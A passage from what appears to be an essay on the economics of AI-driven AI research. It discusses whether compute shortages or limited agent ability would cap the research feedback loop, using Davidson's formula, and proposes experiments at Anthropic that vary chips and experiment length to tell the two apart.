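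A shortage of experiments would keep the third figure low. In Davidson's formula with equal weights, 1% more labour speeds up research by 0.5% today. If ρ is −0.2, that falls to 0.2% once labour has grown a thousandfold, because compute is then scarce relative to labour. A loop could therefore be strong enough to accelerate at first and then weaken. But the figure could also be low today because agents still can't do much of the work. Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute into a single measure of effort, so a low value doesn't show whether skill, chips or waiting time is responsible.

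The evidence will become more useful as AI takes over more of the work. If Claude could do 90% of Anthropic's research tasks, the remaining human tasks would allow at least a tenfold speedup. If the pace of progress still hadn't doubled, experiments would be a much more likely explanation. Anthropic could check by giving some teams more chips and others shorter experiments. If extra chips helped, the teams had been short of compute. If only the shorter experiments helped, the teams had been waiting for results that more chips could not speed up.
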